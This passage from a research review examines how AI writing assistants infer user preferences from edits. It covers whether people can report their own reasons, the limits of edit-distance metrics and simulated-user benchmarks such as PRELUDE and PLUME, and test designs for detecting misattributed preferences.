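Both studies also rely largely on people's answers being accurate. Basu and colleagues had no independent measure of what their participants wanted, and Peng and colleagues judged the robots against features that the same people had selected.

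### Whether people know their own reasons

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca et al., 2026) compared what people chose with what they said had influenced them. The study measured when people want an AI to draft an email, not how they want the email to read, so it is only indirect evidence about edits.

Fifty people who regularly handle work email read scenarios that varied in four ways: how urgent the email was, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was, and whether the request was routine. There were 16 scenarios, one for each combination. Each person saw 15 pairs of scenarios and, for each pair, chose the one in which they would rather have a draft from an AI. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

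Effort correlated at 0.597 with how strongly people wanted a draft, and urgency at about zero, yet people ranked urgency first. The researchers then tried to predict the 750 choices with three sets of weights.

| Basis for the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
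| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. Effort came a close second in people's rankings, with a mean rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency, so people overrated urgency but did not overlook effort. The weights in the last row also came from the same choices they predicted, which probably overstates their accuracy, yet the gain over what people said was only 3.6 percentage points.

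The timing of the question seems to matter. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave right after making a choice, but in 66% when they looked back at the end. An assistant that asks about a particular edit straight away may therefore get a better answer than a settings page that asks about preferences in general.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case for distrusting people's explanations of their own choices. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

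Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgments. Instead, people name whatever cause seems plausible, so they are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In another of their studies, a passage about a baby's messy crib had no measurable effect on a story's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. They concede that some participants in the position study may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking silly.

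Smith and Miller published the main reply in 1978. According to the summary on PhilArchive, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and made a claim that no evidence could refute. The last objection has some merit, since Nisbett and Wilson attribute even correct reports to a theory that happened to be right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. On this view, people can introspect on how they make a decision without knowing every psychological cause behind it.

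Better evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

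Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for working out the weights. The observers did worse than the people who made the choices, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. A system that learns from edits is in the observers' position, which is a good reason to think that asking users can reveal something it would miss by watching them. But accuracy varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate.

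The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues listed the attributes on the screen and told people in advance to notice how they decided, whereas shoppers don't think of position as a reason to prefer a stocking. People can probably report that they edited for length or tone. They are less likely to realise that they cut a paragraph because cutting was easy, or kept a phrase because it was already in the draft, so the assistant has to infer those influences from how they edit.

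The wording of the question may matter too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 people. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. People's rankings of seven broad qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much they personally rewarded length, but their requests for shorter or longer answers did, even requests from earlier conversations. The survey didn't ask about length, so the study doesn't show that people would misjudge their own length preferences if asked.

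People also perceived longer answers as more factual. A user who calls an edited version "more informative" may therefore be responding partly to its length, so the assistant still has to work out which feature the comment refers to.

### Asking, showing or waiting

Asking the user about an edit is most useful when two explanations are about equally likely and would call for different drafts on an upcoming task. The question should come soon after the edit and refer to something the user can see, for example "Did you cut the opening because of the joke or the length?" The user should also be able to answer "neither" or "I don't know". An open answer can reveal a different reason, such as a wrong shipping date, that comparing short and formal drafts could not. But asking after every edit would soon take more time than it saves.

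The assistant could instead show what it has inferred, such as "I keep emails to clients short", and let the user correct it when convenient. The user could then also catch errors of scope, such as a rule that covers everyone when it should cover only clients. Lai and colleagues recommend showing people what their choices reveal, and in the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, such corrections improved predictions. But almost anyone would accept "prefers concise emails" as a description of themselves. If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, a user may confirm a wrong explanation because it sounds sensible. It would be safer to show the rival explanation beside it.

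Waiting requires nothing from the user now and makes sense while both explanations lead to the same draft. But it can be slow. Chen and colleagues had about six conversations per person, and the weights they estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with those from the other half, although people did seem to differ in stable ways. An assistant that waits should keep the original edits, so that if a later edit changes brevity or formality but not both, it can use that edit to interpret the earlier ones too.

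## Checking whether the right cause was learned

Developers usually judge a system that learns from edits by whether its users edit less over time. For the client emails, this measure can't show whether the system learned the wrong cause, because a system that credits brevity and one that credits formality will both write short, formal emails, and the user will be happy with either.

Overall accuracy is still a weak measure even if the two features sometimes lead to different predictions. Suppose the user cares only about formality, and a system that has learned this correctly predicts for 90% of drafts whether the user will edit them. A second system credits brevity instead. In 95 of every 100 drafts, brevity and formality lead to the same prediction, so the second system does just as well. In the other five they lead to opposite predictions, and the second system is right only 10% of the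 time. Its overall accuracy is 86%. A gap of four percentage points is easy to miss, and in a sample of 100 drafts it could well be due to chance. On the five drafts where the predictions differ, the gap is 80 points. Developers should therefore score such drafts separately, and create more if there are too few.

### A two-by-two test

One way to create them is to cross the two features, so that the user receives short and long drafts in both a formal and an informal tone. The facts should be right in all of them, and the long drafts should say the same things as the short ones in more words. Each possible cause then predicts its own pattern of edits:

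| What the user wants | Short, formal | Short, informal | Long, formal | Long, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | No change | No change | Shortens | Shortens |
| Formality | No change | Makes formal | No change | Makes formal |
| Both | No change | Makes formal | Shortens | Shortens and makes formal |
| Only correct facts | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The draft client email was long and informal. A user who wants brevity and a user who wants formality will both edit it, and both might delete the same joke.

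Suppose the user receives ten drafts of each kind, in random order, and edits 1 of the short formal drafts, 8 of the short informal ones, 2 of the long formal ones and 9 of the long informal ones. They edit 55% of the long drafts and 45% of the short ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. They edit 85% of the informal drafts and 15% of the formal ones, a difference of 70 points, so formality explains the edits better than length does. If the user wanted drafts to be both short and formal, the two differences would be about equal.

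Most users would not work through forty test drafts, so developers could run the full test with paid volunteers, while an assistant in everyday use could occasionally write one of the two mixed kinds of draft. The result holds only for the recipients in the test, so detecting a scope error requires repeating the test with other recipients, such as friends or colleagues. Haste can also look like a preference for brevity, because a hurried user cuts long drafts and leaves short ones alone. Checking whether the cuts continue when the user has time helps distinguish the two.

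### Text that users accept

The test counts an unedited draft as one that suits the user, but people accept a lot of text that doesn't sound like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some texts alone, and for others they edited drafts a language model had written from their notes, so most of the facts were already right.

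Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by a model trained to recognise authors. But the edited versions remained much closer to the language model's style than to what the same people wrote alone. They also resembled other participants' edited versions more than the writer's own unaided work. Participants still considered the edited versions just as representative of their style as their unaided work. They may be right, since the measure could pick up habits that people don't care about. Either way, a system that treats edited versions as samples of the user's style will also learn much of its own style from them.

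In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers told writers to edit a machine-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so the first study's main analysis recorded only whether a writer had made any.

### How well edit distance tracks learning

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined the measures in PRELUDE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built to test CIPHER. For each kind of text, they gave language models different subsets of the simulated user's true preferences, from none to all. They calculated how closely the quality of the information a model received matched the quality of its writing.

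The study measured the quality of the inferred preference descriptions in two ways. "Accuracy" records whether a description is closer to the right preference than to those for other kinds of text, and "similarity" is GPT-4o's rating of how close the description is to the true preference. For the writing, the study compared edit distance with a component-by-component judgement, in which GPT-4o rates how clearly the text shows each part of the true preference, from −2 to 2, and the ratings are averaged. Better descriptions should lead to less editing and higher ratings, so description quality should have a correlation close to −1 with edit distance and close to 1 with the judgement.

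| Benchmark | Edit distance and accuracy | Edit distance and similarity | Component judgement and accuracy | Component judgement and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRELUDE | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| PRELUDE, with the user writing from scratch | −0.09 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| PLUME | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

A correlation of −0.43 means that accuracy accounts for about 18% of the variation in edit distance. For emails alone the correlation was −0.26.

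The figures for PLUME, the paper's own benchmark, look far worse, and the middle row suggests why. It uses the same preferences as the first row, but the correlation nearly vanishes when the user writes a separate text instead of editing the draft. PLUME's users also write separately, and two people can follow the same instructions without sharing many words. In one example, GPT-4o summarised an article on hot dogs twice as a haiku and once in a plain sentence. The edit distance was 17 between the two haikus but 16 between the first haiku and the sentence. The near-zero correlations are therefore a reason not to use edit distance on texts written separately, and −0.43 is the more relevant figure for actual edits.

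GPT-4o judged both the descriptions and the texts, so its own habits could have inflated the 0.73 correlation between the two scores. A bigger problem for detecting misattribution is that the models in this test had only true preferences, some with parts missing. The correlation shows that the judgement can detect when a system has missed something, but not whether it can detect when a system has learned something false.

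The judgement would often fail to reveal a false preference, because it rates the output only on the parts of the true preference. If the user wants only formality, a formal email gets the top score whether it has 90 words or 300. A system that has learned "formal and short" therefore scores as well as one that has learned "formal".

### What PLUME changed

PLUME uses the same kinds of source text as PRELUDE, but Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replaced PRELUDE's preferences. Many of those overlapped or asked for what a language model does anyway. For example, four of the five preferences for summaries include "short", "brief" or "concise". PRELUDE's preferences also range from one item to six.

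In PLUME, each preference has four parts, which overlap as little as possible and differ from how the model writes by default. For encyclopedia articles, for example, the user wants rhymes, modern slang, semicolons and the style of a screenplay. Knowing the true preference therefore matters much more than in PRELUDE. It raises the component judgement for emails by about 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 in PRELUDE.

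PLUME also changes the procedure by having the assistant and the simulated user write separately. The draft therefore can't influence the user, and the assistant can learn even when its draft was nearly good enough. PLUME also tells the assistant which user it is writing for, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues consider working out the kind of text a separate problem.

These changes make it easier to measure whether a system has noticed a trait, but they remove much of the difficulty of working out which trait explains an edit. If a summary rhymes throughout, a wish for rhyme is almost the only explanation. Brevity and formality are hard to tell apart because they occur together and because models often produce both unasked. A system could do very well on PLUME and still choose the wrong one of these two traits to explain the edits to the client emails.

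### False preferences that change nothing

PROSE's check against the user's other texts sometimes removed useful preferences, such as "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a user who liked them and used them freely. Removing false preferences, such as "be concise and direct", barely raised the scores, because the assistant had ignored them or would have written that way anyway.

A misattribution can stay hidden in the same way. If the model already writes concisely by default, adding "be concise" doesn't change its drafts. The instruction gives the user nothing to object to, so months of light editing are no evidence that the user actually prefers concise writing.

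The error can surface in several ways. The next task may call for the opposite of the learned preference, as when a client sends six questions and needs a long answer. Two preferences may conflict, as in a letter that can't be both short and formal. Or the developer may switch to a new model that writes longer responses by default, or that follows instructions more strictly and so treats a casual phrase in the stored preferences as a rule. The user then sees the assistant behave differently, although nobody has changed those preferences.

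A developer could look for such errors in advance by deleting one stored preference at a time and rewriting a varied set of emails. If the emails don't change, the user's past satisfaction isn't evidence for or against that preference. The developer could then reverse the preference, for example to "write at length", and see whether the user minds.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

A developer who simulates a user writes the hidden preference, so they can check whether the system inferred it correctly. They can also repeat the test hundreds of times and deliberately add incidental changes to the edits. For example, they could simulate a user who cares only about formality, make the formal versions nearly always shorter, and count how often the system infers a preference for brevity. No test with real users allows this much control. However, neither PRELUDE nor PLUME is set up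 to add incidental changes deliberately.

A drawback of simulated users is that models from one family often fill every role. In CIPHER's tests, GPT-4 wrote the drafts, edited them and inferred the reasons for the edits. In PROSE's tests, GPT-4o was the user, the judge and one of the four assistants. If a model associates children's stories with whimsy when it edits, a copy of it is likely to make the same association when it explains the edit, though a person might have meant something else. The simulated user also edits only to satisfy the hidden preference, never for other reasons such as a meeting or a wrong shipping date.

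Gröner and Chiou gave a similar editing task to GPT-4o and to people. When GPT-4o simulated the user, a single edit was enough for both methods of learning from edits to beat an assistant that learned nothing. With people, using past edits as examples brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. With the method that stored preferences, people's edited versions came closer to the drafts, but the researchers hesitate to credit the method because everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. GPT-4o's edited versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, so it gave the learner far more text to work with. People's ratings of the drafts correlated with edit distance at only −0.32.

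In a much larger comparison, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each person using their profile. Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings matched the real ones almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99), but they matched individuals' rankings poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.22 when GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and 0.11 when it had its own conversations. People's own ratings and rankings agreed at 0.57.

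A simulation like this could identify which of two methods works better on average, but it is a poor guide to what one person wants, which is what an edit learner has to find. The simulated users also tended to repeat phrases from their profiles, which real people rarely did. In a test of edit learning, this would reveal the hidden preference. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first chatbot on the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, although the order was random. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that better simulation methods exist.

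Other studies found related problems in tests of AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform in style and too positive in their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulations underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones, so developers can't correct the error with one fixed adjustment. Models can also be poor judges. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict whether real users would like personalised research reports, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

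The two-by-two test is especially hard to run on simulated users. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model fills in whatever its instructions leave open based on all the text in its context so far. The same simulated user may become a lawyer after receiving a stiff draft and a student after a chatty one, in which case the test would compare two different people.

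To detect this, they ask the simulated user about something the draft could not have changed, such as their age or race, and compare the answers between conditions. The measure is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. If 70% of simulated users say they are over 40 after a formal draft and 50% after an informal one, the TVD is 0.2. A real person's age doesn't depend on the draft, so the figure should be near zero, apart from some sampling noise. Stating more about the user at the start reduced the drift when the added details were relevant to the experiment. Less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

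### What the human evaluations tested

The tests of CIPHER and PROSE on people were small. By majority vote, seven raters preferred CIPHER's summaries to ones written from past edits in 11 of 15 pairs. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to CIPHER would occur about 6% of the time. Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER had a win rate of 23.7% against summaries written from the true preference. Fifteen majority votes can't produce that percentage, so it may be a misprint for 26.7%.

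Three people edited summaries to fit stated preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the summaries written from the true preference. Some edits are therefore likely even when a system has learned the right preference.

PROSE's 16 participants compared 20 pairs of texts for each rival method, and mostly preferred PROSE combined with the user's own examples.

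These results give some support to the rankings from the simulations. But nobody edited for reasons of their own and then checked whether the system had inferred those reasons correctly.

### Benchmarks from real edits

Newer datasets fill part of this gap. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) introduces EditRecBench, a benchmark built from logs of real chatbot conversations. It tests whether a model can predict the changes a user will request after receiving a text or other output. Some requests proved inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained a filter to hold back suggestions that were probably wrong. A model can score well without identifying the reason for a request, since a user who likes brevity and one who has a word limit can both ask to "make it shorter".

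Jeong and colleagues had real clinicians' edits but no public dataset of such edits to build on, so they created a partly synthetic one covering 5,821 hospital admissions. GPT-5.5 edited machine-written drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written, and nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits they checked to be reasonable. Another step sorted the edits into general improvements and personal preferences, a distinction that matters for any system that learns one person's preferences. It agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, about as often as a coin toss would, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16.

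Baumler and colleagues released the texts from their study, including each participant's edits and unaided writing, which gives independent evidence of the participant's style. Participants also reported what types of edits they had made, but not why they made each one. A benchmark for misattribution would need both the editor's reason, recorded soon after the edit, and later tasks in which the rival reasons call for different texts. None of these three datasets has both.

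### Warning signs in use

In everyday use there is no hidden preference to compare with, and a controlled test is seldom practical. Some patterns should still make a developer suspicious:

- The user keeps undoing the same feature, for example by adding sentences to emails that the assistant has started to shorten. Users may also complain about this, since people who corrected a robot in an earlier study noticed when it spoiled things that had been right.
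- Editing falls for clients but rises for friends. The total can improve while a scope error gets worse.
- Style edits shrink, but the user corrects the same kind of fact every week.
- The user discards more drafts and starts from a blank page, which a system that measures only edits will not count.
- The inferred reason changes when a different model explains the same edits.
- The user edits less and also spends less time reading, so they may have stopped checking.
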